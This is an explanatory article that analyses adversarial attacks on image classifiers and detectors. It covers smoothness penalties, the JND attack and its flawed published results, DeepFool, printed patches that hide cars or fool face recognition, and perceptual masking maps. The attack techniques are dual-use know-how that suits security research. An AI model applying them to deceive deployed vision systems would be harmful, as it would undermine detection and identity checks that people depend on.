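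In the 2015 paper, thirteen people also compared pairs of reconstructions and chose the one "whose content is more easily understood". Some regularisation was always better than none, and strong regularisation was much better for very deep layers. But the test varied the two penalties together, so it can't show what either did alone. The test also didn't measure realism, since an image can be easy to understand without looking like a photograph. *Deep Image Prior* (2017) calls TV a weak prior for natural images and shows that reconstructions from a network's deeper layers are still noisy when TV is used.

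### Squared differences reward blur

Akan, Genc and Yarman Vural (2020), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Machines to Generate Adversarial Images*, brought both penalties into the attack, on the grounds that they make a random image look more natural. Their TV uses squared differences. The 2021 version divides by the image's height, width and number of colour channels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \frac{1}{HWC} \sum_{i \sim j} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

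The sum runs over every pair of horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels, $i$ and $j$, in each colour channel.

Squared TV penalises a sharp edge more than a gradual one. The row 100, 100, 180, 180 has one difference of 80, so its squared TV is 6,400, leaving out the division. If the edge becomes the ramp 100, 127, 153, 180, the differences are 27, 26 and 27, and squared TV falls to 2,134. An attack that minimises squared TV can therefore reduce the penalty by two-thirds by blurring the edge. Absolute TV is 80 in both cases, because it depends only on the total rise. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which designs adversarial patches for traffic signs, uses absolute differences because they preserve edges better.

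The gradients show the same thing. An interior pixel $x$ appears in four differences, one for each neighbour, so

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{TV}}{\partial x} = \frac{2}{HWC}\big(4x - \text{sum of the four neighbours}\big) = \frac{8}{HWC}\,(x - \bar{n})$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average of the four neighbours. Moving down this gradient shifts every pixel towards that average, and repeating the step blurs the picture. The gradient of absolute TV, with horizontal and vertical differences counted separately, is simply the number of neighbours darker than the pixel minus the number that are brighter. It is zero halfway up a slope, however steep, and 4 at an isolated bright dot, however faint. Where two neighbours are equal, the gradient has no single value, and software has to pick one or smooth out the kink.

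### TV on the image or on the perturbation

Rudin's method started from a noisy picture and Mahendran and Vedaldi's from pure noise, so lowering TV improved the image in both cases. An attack usually starts from a good photograph, where the gradient of squared TV is non-zero wherever a pixel differs from its neighbours' average. The penalty therefore pulls the image away from the original before the attack has changed anything. On the row 100, 100, 180, 180, the gradient, again without the division, is 0, −160, 160, 0. One descent step of size 0.05 turns the row into 100, 108, 172, 180.

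The alternative is to apply TV to the perturbation alone. The table compares the two on the same row.

| Change | Resulting row | Absolute TV of the image | Squared TV of the image | Squared TV of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 100, 180, 180 | 80 | 6,400 | 0 |
| Softened edge | 100, 127, 153, 180 | 80 | 2,134 | 4,374 |
| Noise of +4, −4, +4, −4 | 104, 96, 184, 176 | 104 | 7,872 | 192 |
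| Noise of −4, +4, −4, +4 | 96, 104, 176, 184 | 88 | 5,312 | 192 |
| Everything 40 levels brighter | 140, 140, 220, 220 | 80 | 6,400 | 0 |

The two noise patterns differ only in sign, but one raises the image's squared TV, while the other happens to soften the edge and lowers the squared TV below that of the clean original. TV on the perturbation gives both patterns the same score and penalises the softened edge heavily. The gradient of this version is also zero at the original image, so it doesn't push the first step away from that image. Neither version penalises the uniform brightening in the last row, because adding a constant to every pixel leaves the differences between pixels unchanged.

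The strength of whole-image TV depends on its weight. Akan and colleagues report weights of 10 for TV and 1 for the squared L2 distance on CIFAR-10, and 1 for TV and 10 for the squared L2 distance on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. If a pixel lies beside a vertical edge of 80 grey levels, one of its four neighbours is 80 levels away, so the pixel differs from their average by 20. If only TV and the L2 term acted on this pixel, they would balance after it moved about 0.26 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and about 0.00005 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is so small because the formula divides TV by 150,528 values but does not divide the L2 term.

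In the 2020 paper, the penalties helped on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. Over ten ImageNet images, the spatial correlation coefficient, which compares fine detail, was 0.85 with the two penalties and 0.21 without them. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.06 either way. The 2021 attack also scored better with both penalties than with neither. With the published weights, though, TV has almost no effect on ImageNet, so either the code weights the terms differently from the formula or the 2021 improvement there came from something else.

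### Smooth but large perturbations

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) applies the total variation penalty to the perturbation. It attacks certified classifiers, which give a label and, when they can, a guarantee that no image within a certain L-p distance would get a different one. The usual attack finds an image just across the boundary between two labels, which is too close for a strong guarantee. The paper's Shadow Attack moves the image much further past the boundary, so that the classifier gives the wrong label and also certifies it. The certificate is still technically true, because the original photograph lies outside the certified distance.

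Such an attack needs a perturbation that is large by any L-p norm, but the TV penalty stays small if the perturbation is smooth. Suppose a shadow darkens a row of 224 pixels by an amount that rises evenly from 0 grey levels at one end to 60 at the other. The changes to neighbouring pixels differ by only 0.27 levels, and the squared TV of the whole perturbation is about 16. Random noise of plus or minus 4 levels has a squared TV of about 7,100 on average, although its largest change is one-fifteenth of the shadow's.

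To limit uniform shifts, Ghiasi and colleagues add a penalty on the average absolute change in each colour channel. A third term penalises differences between the red, green and blue changes, so that the perturbation mostly lightens and darkens the picture without tinting it. A stricter version applies one grey perturbation to all three channels. This version succeeded on 98.5% of the images on which the classifier did not abstain, compared with 100% for the three-channel version.

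At one setting on CIFAR-10, the average certified radius was 0.65 for the adversarial images and 0.47 for natural ones. At the same setting on ImageNet, it was 0.38 for the adversarial images and 0.61 for natural ones, so the false certificates were weaker than the genuine ones.

Ghiasi and colleagues say that their perturbations are often less perceptible than the usual L-p-bounded ones. They show images made with different TV weights, one of the few tests to vary TV alone, but they report no experiment with observers. A smooth shadow may well pass for natural lighting if viewers can't see the original, but in a side-by-side test, a difference of 60 grey levels at one end of the image would be obvious.

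### Keeping pixels in range

BR is much simpler than TV. For a pixel value $p$,

$$\mathrm{BR}(p) = \max(0,\; -p,\; p - 255)$$

This is the number of grey levels by which $p$ overshoots the range, or zero if it stays inside.

Akan and colleagues' bounded-range (BR) penalty sums the distance by which each pixel value falls outside the range 0 to 255, then divides by the number of pixels. Before the division, the gradient for each pixel is −1 below 0, +1 above 255 and 0 in between, so gradient descent moves out-of-range values back at a constant rate. Mahendran and Vedaldi's sixth-power penalty pulls nearly every pixel towards the mean, whereas BR has no effect on an image whose pixels are all in range, as they are in most photographs at the start.

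BR is a penalty rather than a limit, so it also can't guarantee that pixels stay in range. With the 2021 settings for ImageNet, BR alone would need about 150 million steps to bring a pixel from 258 back to 255, while the dog's label in the previous section changed after 63 steps. Akan and colleagues acknowledge that BR gives no guarantee, and they clamp any pixels still out of range.

Clamping, or clipping, replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 255 with 255. If the attack clips after every step, no pixel is out of range when BR is computed, so BR is always zero. At most, software may assign BR a slope at exactly 0 and 255, where it has a kink, and so move pure black and pure white pixels inwards by a negligible amount. If the attack clips only once, at the end, BR could help. When an attack depends on a pixel reaching 258, the final clip lowers that pixel by three grey levels,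 which might restore the correct label. A strong enough BR would keep the pixel closer to 255, so that clipping changes it less. Akan and colleagues don't say when they clip.

A change of variables makes out-of-range values impossible from the start. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* takes this approach. On the 0 to 255 scale, the attacker writes each pixel as

$$x = 127.5\,(\tanh w + 1)$$

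and optimises $w$, which can take any value. Since $\tanh w$ lies between −1 and 1, $x$ always lies between 0 and 255. The drawback is that pixels near the ends become sluggish. At grey level 250, a small change in $w$ moves the pixel only about 8% as far as it would at mid-grey, and exact black or white would need an infinite $w$.

An 8-bit file requires whole numbers, which none of these methods produces. A pixel at 127.4 is in range, so its BR is zero and clipping leaves it unchanged, but saving the image rounds it to 127. If the original came from an 8-bit file and every pixel has moved by less than half a grey level, saving the adversarial image restores the original, and the model classifies it correctly again. An attacker who wants to save the image has to round it first and then check that the model still misclassifies it.

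### Total variation in printed patches

Attacks on real cameras often use a visible printed patch. The TV penalty mainly helps the pattern survive printing and photographing, which tend to lose sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) credits Mahmood Sharif and colleagues, who printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition, with introducing TV to such attacks, along with a penalty on colours that printers can't reproduce.

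Recent work still uses TV in much the same way. *CDUPatch* (2025) uses it to reduce visual noise in printable patches, and *SwitchPatch* (2025) uses it to stop the patch from overfitting to digital images. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) pairs its smoothness penalty with a minimum variance, because too much smoothing would remove the colour variation the attack needs.

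Three papers from 2026 vary the total variation (TV) penalty while keeping the rest of the attack fixed. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) optimised long strips that surround a car and hide it from a detector in aerial pictures. They measured how much the strips reduced the detector's confidence that an object was there.

| TV weight | Reduction in confidence |
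|---|---|
| 0 | 33.2% |
| 1 | 80.8% |
| 2.5 | 79.4% |
| 4 | 76.2% |
| 5.5 | 72.5% |
| 20 | 53.5% |
| 40 | 47.2% |

The decline at high weights makes sense, since at 40 the patch was almost a single colour. Surprisingly, the patch without TV did even worse than this nearly plain one. Woo and Lee suggest that such a patch is too irregular for stable physical use, but they made these measurements on digital images, before printing. A likelier reason is that their training randomly rescales and rotates the patch, so without TV the optimiser would produce fine detail that these changes average away. They chose their default weight of 2.5 partly because the patch looked less unnatural to them, and they report no test with other viewers.

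*AdvScene* (2026) found a smaller effect. It placed patches in 3D reconstructions of real scenes, viewed them from many positions and compared four TV weights from 0 to 5. Higher weights helped a little near the distance the patch was optimised for, but the patch worked over about the same range of distances and angles. Training the patch on many simulated viewpoints helped far more.

*From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested patches displayed on a smartphone held near the mouth to stop a camera from recognising the phone's owner. The paper argues that smoothness matters less on a screen than in print, and that dropping the TV penalty allows a wider range of patterns. But the patches fooled the camera in 56% of trials with the penalty and 48% without it, and those made with it also did slightly better against two online face-recognition systems. With five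 volunteers and about 125 trials per version, the difference on the camera could easily be due to chance.

### What a low penalty guarantees

These three experiments measured whether the attack worked, not whether people found the result natural. The evidence on naturalness comes from Mahendran and Vedaldi's small test of reconstructions from noise, and from comparisons that changed both penalties at once. Part of the question can be answered from the formulas alone.

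A bounded-range (BR) penalty of zero guarantees that every pixel value is within the range a screen can display, though the values may still need rounding. It doesn't guarantee that the image looks natural, since television static made of random values between 0 and 255 also has a BR of zero. Clipping keeps pixel values in range more reliably, so an attack that already clips at every step loses practically nothing by dropping BR.

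A low TV means that the image, or the perturbation, is smooth on average. When TV is computed on the whole image, a plain grey square has the lowest possible score, and a sharp photograph of gravel scores worse than a blurred one. A step of four grey levels adds the same amount to TV in grass as in clear sky, although people notice it more easily in the sky. Penalizing the TV of the perturbation does, however, directly discourage fine grain.

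Averaging over the whole image weakens even that effect. If an attack raises one value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 100 grey levels and changes nothing else, the squared TV of the perturbation is 40,000, but averaging over the image's 150,528 values reduces it to 0.27. Random noise of plus or minus one grey level on every value scores about 4, fifteen times as much, yet in most pictures the dot would be far easier to see than the noise.

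## How does the just-noticeable-difference attack work, and what did its authors measure?

Akan and colleagues introduced their attack in 2020 and tried it on a handful of pictures. They call it "JND", after the just-noticeable difference, the threshold it searches for. In 2021 they added larger experiments and comparisons with three older attacks, and the journal *Signal, Image and Video Processing* published that version in 2022.

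### The cost and the step

At step $k$, the 2021 attack computes a cost with four terms:

$$\mathrm{Cost}(x(k)) = \lambda_1 \mathrm{Loss}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda_2 \|x(k) - x(0)\|_2^2 + \lambda_3 \mathrm{BR}(x(k)) + \lambda_4 \mathrm{TV}(x(k))$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's output for the current image, $x(0)$ is the original photograph and the four $\lambda$ values are weights. For a classifier, the loss is cross-entropy. The 2020 version had a weight on the L2 term only. The attack then moves every pixel down the gradient of this cost:

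$$x(k+1) = x(k) - \alpha\, \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{Cost}(x(k))}{\partial x(k)}$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the length of the step. The attack stops at step $K$, the first step at which the label is wrong, and $x(K)$ is the adversarial image. Akan and colleagues adapted the procedure from style transfer, in which a program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the picture takes on the style of, say, a painting.

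| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weight, $\lambda_1$ | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| L2 weight, $\lambda_2$ | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| BR weight, $\lambda_3$ | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| TV weight, $\lambda_4$ | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate, $\alpha$ | 0.05 | 0.0001 | not given |

The L2 term and its gradient are zero at the original photograph, so the term has no effect on the first step. At each later step, it pulls every pixel back towards its original value by a fixed share, $2\alpha\lambda_2$, of the distance the pixel has moved. With the CIFAR-10 settings this share is 10%, so the effect of the early steps soon fades. With the ImageNet settings it is 0.2%, so the L2 term could have undone at most about 12% of any movement over the 63 steps that changed the dog's label. Akan and colleagues nevertheless consider the term essential, because without it the image drifted away from the original.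 They report the same drift with a distance other than L2.

### Which label the attack aims at

The formula as printed changes the image in the wrong direction. Akan and colleagues define $y$ as the true label, and going down the gradient of the loss for that label makes the model more confident in it. If the model correctly classified a picture as "dog" with 90% confidence, its confidence would rise towards 99%, and the attack would normally never end.

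The formula works if $y$ is a false label that the attacker has chosen. Other parts of the 2021 paper support this reading. Its plots show the model's confidence in "the target class", and Akan and colleagues write that the method can also make non-targeted attacks "when given an incorrect label". They don't say how they picked the false labels for the classification tests. The choice affects the measured threshold, since making a model label a husky as a malamute usually takes a smaller change to the image than making it label the husky as a teapot.

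Read this way, the attack is close to the fast gradient value method (FGV), one of the methods it is compared with. FGV, from Rozsa, Rudd and Boult's *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (2016), works like FGSM but keeps the gradient's values instead of only their signs. For the four pixels in the FGSM example, with gradient entries 0.8, −0.02, 0.003 and −1.5, FGSM changes all four equally, while FGV changes the fourth 500 times as much as the third. Without its three extra terms, the JND attack is FGV repeated many times and aimed at a chosen label. The step sizes on CIFAR-10 are also similar. The JND attack multiplies the loss gradient by $\alpha\lambda_1$, which is 0.5, and Akan and colleagues ran FGV with 0.4.

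The remaining difference is that FGV, as they ran it, moves away from the true label, while the JND attack moves towards a false one. Suppose a classifier has only two labels and gives "dog" 99% and "cat" 1%. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to each label's score has a size of 0.01 when the attack moves away from "dog", and 0.99 when it moves towards "cat". The first step towards "cat" is therefore 99 times as long, although both attacks push the pixels in the same direction in this example. FGSM avoids this difference in step length by discarding the gradient's size.

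### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, try to calculate the shortest route to a wrong label directly. For a linear classifier with score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

For the earlier two-input classifier with weights 3 and 4 and a score of 10, this gives (−1.2, −1.6), with length 2. This perturbation moves the input exactly onto the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies the perturbation by 1.02 to get across. Its length is then 2.04, compared with 2.1 for the procedure that took fixed steps of 0.3.

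With more than two labels, DeepFool must find the nearest boundary. For each other label $k$, it calculates the distance by dividing the gap between the current label's score and label $k$'s score by the length of the difference between the two scores' gradients. Suppose "dog" leads "wolf" by 3 points and "cat" by 4, and the gradient differences have lengths 1 and 2, respectively. The boundary with "wolf" is then 3 units away and the boundary with "cat" is 2, so DeepFool moves the image toward "cat", even though "wolf" has the higher score.

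DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image and takes the step. Because a deep network is not linear, it repeats the calculation until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that this usually took fewer than three rounds. DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation, but its perturbations were much shorter than FGSM's. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, they averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM with $\epsilon$ set just high enough to fool the network on 90% of the images.

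DeepFool matters as a benchmark because it is untargeted, and no targeted attack can succeed with a smaller perturbation than the best untargeted one. Changing an image's label from "dog" to "cat" is only one way to make the model stop labeling it "dog". DeepFool can miss the smallest perturbation, so a targeted attack may sometimes do better, but a large and consistent advantage would need explaining.

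### The CIFAR-10 results

On CIFAR-10, Akan and colleagues attacked VGG16, a standard image classifier that labelled 88% of the unaltered pictures correctly. It misclassified every attack image. The table gives averages over 300 images.

| Attack | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JND | 11.64 | 0.21 | 0.004 | 0.998 |
| DeepFool | 24.08 | 0.54 | 0.008 | 0.991 |
| FGSM | 33.4 | 0.70 | 0.020 | 0.989 |
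| FGV | 42.11 | 1.12 | 0.082 | 0.985 |

The JND attack scores best on every measure, and its L2 distance is 2.6 times smaller than DeepFool's.

A second experiment on CIFAR-10 casts doubt on the first. Akan and colleagues took 500 test images and ran three of the attacks until the model gave a wrong label with a set confidence. They repeated the FGSM and FGV steps as many times as needed, although both were originally single-step methods.

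| Attack | Confidence | Steps | SSIM | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JND | 25% | 91.3 | 0.9981 | 0.163 |
| FGSM | 25% | 126.1 | 0.9962 | 0.393 |
| FGV | 25% | 269.2 | 0.9902 | 0.236 |
| JND | 60% | 125.2 | 0.9969 | 0.265 |
| FGSM | 60% | 143.5 | 0.9935 | 0.403 |
| FGV | 60% | 294.8 | 0.9892 | 0.458 |

When a wrong label has 60% confidence, the true label can have at most 40%, so the attack has clearly crossed the boundary. FGSM reached 60% confidence with an average L2 of 0.403 in the second experiment, but needed 0.70 in the first just to produce a wrong label. FGV needed 0.458 in the second and 1.12 in the first. Either the first experiment pushed the older attacks well past the boundary, or it used worse settings for them. The JND attack still has the smallest perturbations at 60% confidence, but FGSM's are only 1.5 times as large, compared with 3.3 times in the first experiment, and FGV's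 are 1.7 times as large, compared with 5.3. DeepFool's 0.54 also looks too high, because DeepFool is meant to stop just across the nearest boundary, yet it went further than FGSM did at 60% confidence.

The JND attack also needed the fewest steps. Akan and colleagues present it as a faster method, but stepping towards a false label could also explain the result, particularly against FGV, whose first steps are tiny when the model is confident. Running FGV and FGSM towards the same false labels would have separated the effect of direction from the effect of the penalties.

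The averages in the JND row of the first table are also odd, because they imply that nearly every pixel value moved by about one grey level. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and changing each by 0.0038 would give an L1 of 11.64, an L2 of 0.21 and an L-infinity that rounds to 0.004, which are exactly the published figures. For a given L2, L1 is largest when every value changes by the same amount, so a less even perturbation with the same L2 would have a smaller L1. FGSM produces even perturbations like this in one step, but an attack that follows the gradient's values should move some pixels far more than others. An error in converting the images between formats might have evened out the changes, though nothing in the paper confirms this.

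### The ImageNet results

On ImageNet, the target was another standard classifier, Inception v3. The quality scores again average 300 images.

| Attack | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JND | 41.09 | 0.1185 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |
| DeepFool | 33.50 | 0.1178 | 0.0042 | 0.9993 |
| FGSM | 400.11 | 1.0012 | 0.0131 | 0.9984 |
| FGV | 239.94 | 0.8493 | 0.0338 | 0.9972 |

DeepFool has a slightly smaller L2 and an L1 about 18% smaller. Nearly matching it on L2 is respectable for a targeted attack, because DeepFool was built to minimise L2 and can choose the easiest label. Akan and colleagues put more weight on L-infinity, which appears to be 21 times smaller for their attack than for DeepFool.

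The average L-infinity of 0.0002 can't be right if the L1 and L2 values are. Each squared change is at most the size of that change times the largest change in the image, so the square of L2 can't exceed L1 times L-infinity. The same limit holds for averages over many images. A value that rounds to 0.0002 is below 0.00025, so with an L1 of 41.09, the average L2 could be at most 0.10, but the published value is 0.1185. If L1 and L2 are correct, the average L-infinity must be at least 0.00034, and it could be far higher. DeepFool's figures are within the limit.

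Akan and colleagues also claim that their attack is much faster than DeepFool. DeepFool checks all 999 other ImageNet labels, so they conclude that it needs nearly 1,000 times as many gradient calculations. This compares one round of DeepFool with one step of their attack, but DeepFool needs only two or three rounds, while the JND attack took 63 steps on the dog picture and 70 on the parrot. If each DeepFool round takes 1,000 gradients, the total is 2,000 to 3,000, or about 30 to 50 times as many as the JND attack needs. In the 2020 paper, the JND attack took 509 steps on a bear and 561 on a rooster, so the same calculation gives only about four to six times as many.

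DeepFool also doesn't have to check all 999 labels. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attacks, describes the number of labels to test as a setting. If DeepFool tests ten other labels, three rounds take about 33 gradients, fewer than the JND attack used on either the dog or the parrot. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed DeepFool at 800 milliseconds per image for GoogLeNet on ImageNet, ten times as long as FGSM. Akan and colleagues give no running times.

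### What the two penalties contributed

To test the penalties, Akan and colleagues ran a baseline without TV and BR. They measured image similarity with SSIM, the spatial correlation coefficient (SCC), the universal quality index (UQI) and visual information fidelity (VIF). UQI is an earlier form of SSIM, and VIF estimates how much of the original's visual information remains in the altered image. All four metrics equal 1 when the images are identical.

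| Measure | CIFAR-10, without penalties | CIFAR-10, with penalties | ImageNet, without penalties | ImageNet, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.953 | 0.998 | 0.963 | 0.9998 |
| UQI | 0.952 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.9998 |
| SCC | 0.917 | 0.943 | 0.9172 | 0.9940 |
| VIF | 0.984 | 0.998 | 0.9842 | 0.9998 |

The penalties improve every score, and they raise SSIM from 0.963 to 0.9998, which is more than the gap between the JND attack and any of its rivals. But Akan and colleagues only removed TV and BR together, so the experiment can't show which one helped. The size of the SSIM gain is also hard to explain, because with the published ImageNet weights TV should barely affect an image, as the previous section calculated, and BR does nothing while the pixels stay in range.

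One possible explanation is that the attacks stopped at different points. According to the captions, the JND images come from the step at which the label first changed, but no step is given for the baseline images. In the 2020 paper, Akan and colleagues also kept some attacks running after the label had changed, so they had later images available. If the baseline images came from the end of a run, they would have had much longer to accumulate noise, with or without the penalties. A fair test would stop both attacks at the first wrong label.

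The 2020 results on CIFAR-10, where the penalties made no clear difference, suggest the same conclusion. This experiment used Inception v3 as the classifier rather than VGG16. With the penalties, UQI was slightly worse (0.68 against 0.75) and VIF was slightly better (0.12 against 0.10). The sample was tiny, with eight images according to the text (half of them made with the penalties) or ten according to the table's caption.

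By 2021, VIF on CIFAR-10 had risen from 0.10 to 0.984 without any penalties, so nearly all of the improvement between the two papers must have come from something other than the penalties. The later paper changed the classifier and tuned the weights, and either change could have had a large effect. Akan and colleagues attribute the weak results on CIFAR-10 to its low resolution. That may be part of the reason, but the same low-resolution images scored close to 1 a year later.

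### The impossible decibels

Akan and colleagues report PSNRs between 338 and 392 dB. On the 0 to 1 scale, 382 dB would mean a typical error of about $10^{-19}$, which is thousands of times smaller than the gap between adjacent 64-bit floating-point numbers near 1. The journal version prints the same values.

The correct PSNRs can be estimated from the L2 norms, because the mean squared error is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of pixel values. The estimates in the recalculated columns below assume that the published norms are on the 0 to 1 scale and that the average L2 norm represents a typical image.

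| Attack | CIFAR-10, published | CIFAR-10, recalculated | ImageNet, published | ImageNet, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JND | 382 | 48.4 | 392 | 70.3 |
| FGSM | 370 | 38.0 | 382 | 51.8 |
| FGV | 371 | 33.9 | 384 | 53.2 |
| DeepFool | 373 | 40.2 | 388 | 70.4 |

The ImageNet figures are for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, the size given in the paper. Inception v3 normally takes pictures of 299 by 299, and the published norms fit that size better. At 224 by 224, FGSM's average L2 of 1.0012 allows an average L1 of at most 388, but its published L1 is 400.11. Using the larger size raises every recalculated ImageNet PSNR by 2.5 dB, which puts the JND attack at 72.8 dB.

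A likely cause of the error is a wrong peak value in the PSNR formula. If the software used $2^{63}$, the limit for 64-bit whole numbers, instead of 255, every result would be about 331 dB too high. Subtracting 331 dB brings six of the eight published figures within 6 dB of the recalculated ones. The other two, for the JND attack and DeepFool on ImageNet, end up about 9 and 14 dB too low, so the wrong peak value can't fully explain the error.

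On CIFAR-10, the difference in PSNR between the JND attack and its baseline also makes no sense, and a wrong peak value can't explain it, because that would add the same amount to both. The baseline has a PSNR of 338 dB, which is 44 dB lower and corresponds to an L2 about 158 times as large. Multiplying the JND attack's L2 of 0.21 by 158 gives 33, or a typical error of about 150 grey levels per value. That much error would ruin the picture, yet the published SSIM for the baseline is 0.953, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. On ImageNet, the same calculation gives the baseline a typical error of about 10 grey levels, which could be consistent with its SSIM of 0.963.

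### What happens when somebody saves the image

An L-infinity of 0.0002 on the 0 to 1 scale is about 0.05 grey levels, a tenth of the smallest change that survives rounding to an 8-bit file. Since this is the average over the images, at most about one image in eight could contain a change of half a grey level or more. For the others, saving to an 8-bit file would restore an 8-bit original exactly, and the attack would fail.

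The published L-infinity is inconsistent with L1 and L2, so it might be a misprint for a larger value, but that would not change the conclusion much. In an image with an L2 of 0.1185, at most about 3,650 of the 150,528 values can have moved by half a grey level or more, so rounding would undo at least 97% of the changes. Perhaps the remaining changes would sometimes be enough to fool the model, but Akan and colleagues do not report rounding the images and running the classifier again to find out.

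DeepFool's ImageNet images have almost the same L2 and the same problem with rounding, although their average L-infinity of 0.0042, about one grey level, suggests that some of the changes would remain. On CIFAR-10, the JND attack's change of about one grey level per value would remain after rounding.

Rounding also affects the claim about natural appearance. If the ImageNet figures are correct, an 8-bit screen would show most of the attack images with the same pixel values as their originals, so they would look identical. The SSIM scores of 0.9998 for the JND attack and 0.9993 for DeepFool would then not show which one looks more natural. Both attacks show that the classifier responds to changes smaller than the steps between pixel values in an image file. This is a legitimate result for measuring the model's threshold, but an attacker who has to send the model an ordinary image file can't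 use it directly.

### How the tuning affected the comparison

Akan and colleagues chose the weights and the step sizes with a grid search, which tries many combinations and keeps the best. The score to maximise was

$$\frac{\mathrm{PSNR} \times \mathrm{SSIM}}{\text{number of steps}}$$

They then used PSNR and SSIM as evidence that their images were better. They tuned on separate images and tuned FGSM and FGV in the same way, which avoids the worst form of the problem. But they left DeepFool at its default settings, and the JND attack's cost function includes the squared L2 distance. For an image of a given size, minimising that distance is the same as maximising PSNR, so a high PSNR mostly confirms that the attack reduced a term in its own cost function.

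If the tuning used the same faulty PSNR, it could also have picked the wrong settings. Suppose one setting reaches 48 dB in 120 steps and another reaches 38 dB in 100 steps, with equal SSIM. The second setting's perturbations are about three times as large, because of the 10 dB gap. With correct PSNRs, the scores are 0.40 and 0.38, so the first setting wins. With 331 dB added to each PSNR, the scores become 3.16 and 3.69, and the second setting wins. The error makes differences in quality almost irrelevant, so the search mainly favors fast settings. Large steps are fast but overshoot, so this could help explain why FGSM and FGV did so badly in the first CIFAR-10 table.

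Akan and colleagues also compared the colour histograms of the original and adversarial images, again on CIFAR-10. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The divergences for the JND images clustered most tightly around zero. A histogram counts colours but does not record where they are, so shuffling all of a photograph's pixels would give a divergence of zero.

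None of these measurements involved people. Akan and colleagues say that the JND images look natural and are consistent with human vision, based on the quality scores and their own inspection of sample pictures. They concede that none of the CIFAR-10 images look natural, because the resolution is so low.

### Targeted attacks and object detectors

For their experiments on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, Akan and colleagues (2020) used RetinaNet, an object detector that outputs a box and a label for each object it finds. They started with a picture of an empty road and changed it until the detector reported a car in the middle. The detector was 91% confident in this car when the attack used the penalties and 89% confident without them. The version without penalties had visible noise, according to the paper.

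In 2021 Akan and colleagues added the reverse attack, altering a picture of a car so that the detector would miss it. The JND attack, FGSM and FGV all succeeded. They say that the JND image was closest to the original, but they show this with enlarged difference pictures and give no distances. Two photographs show that the attack can work on a detector, but they are too few to establish how often it works or whether it beats the alternatives.

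Akan and colleagues report that FGSM and FGV failed on the empty road because they are non-targeted methods, and they present their own method's ability to run both targeted and non-targeted attacks as an advantage. But only the versions they ran have this limitation. FGSM can be made targeted by switching to the target label and reversing the sign of the step, and the same change works for FGV. The JND attack also relies on this change.

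Targeted attacks were also common by then. Rozsa and colleagues describe one from the earliest work on adversarial images, which searched for the smallest perturbation that produced a predefined label. The paper that introduced FGV also contains a targeted method, hot/cold, which moves an image towards a chosen "hot" label and away from its current "cold" one. Akan and colleagues describe hot/cold as a targeted attack in their review of earlier work. According to the *CleverHans* report, DeepFool can't be targeted, "unlike most of the attacks" in the library.

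They also claim, mistakenly, that none of the earlier methods they review enforced perceptual similarity. Rozsa and colleagues argued in 2016 that adversarial images should be measured in terms of just-noticeable differences, because L-p norms match human perception poorly. Their perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS) first aligns the altered image with the original, to allow for small shifts and rotations, and then computes SSIM. An image counts as adversarial only if its PASS is above a threshold. Like the JND attack, PASS uses a formula in place of human viewers. For one picture of a goldfish, Rozsa and colleagues rejected the FGSM and FGV images for GoogLeNet because their scores were too low, but accepted two hot/cold images. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks, also describes PASS as a replacement for the usual L-p distance.

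The comparison also omits the targeted attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which is more similar to the JND attack than those it includes. That attack minimises the squared L2 distance plus a loss that favours a chosen label. The JND attack has the same core but adds the TV and BR penalties, so comparing the two would have helped test whether the penalties add anything. The omitted attack was four years old when the first JND paper appeared. None of the models tested had been trained to resist attacks. No independent group appears to have published a replication of the JND attack or a comparison that corrects the PSNRs.

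## How can models of human visibility thresholds decide where an image may be changed?

The penalties in Akan and colleagues' attack are the same for grass and clear sky, although noise is harder to see in grass. Engineers who compress or watermark pictures account for this difference with a JND map, a grid of numbers that estimates how much each pixel can change before people notice. An attacker can use such a map to put most of the perturbation where people are least likely to see it.

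### Brightness, contrast and texture

The visibility threshold varies across a picture partly because of luminance adaptation. People need a larger change in grey level to notice it in very dark areas than in mid-grey ones, and a slightly larger change in very bright areas. Strong contrast around a pixel also hides small changes to it, an effect called contrast masking. Irregular texture hides even more than a regular pattern with the same contrast. In *Enhanced Just Noticeable Difference Model for Images with Pattern Complexity*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2017) attribute this to how the brain predicts what it sees. It can work out the rule behind a row of stripes, so a flaw stands out, but it finds no such rule in random texture.

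Many pixel-level maps descend from one that Chou and Li published in 1995. Its luminance term depends on $B$, the average grey level around the pixel:

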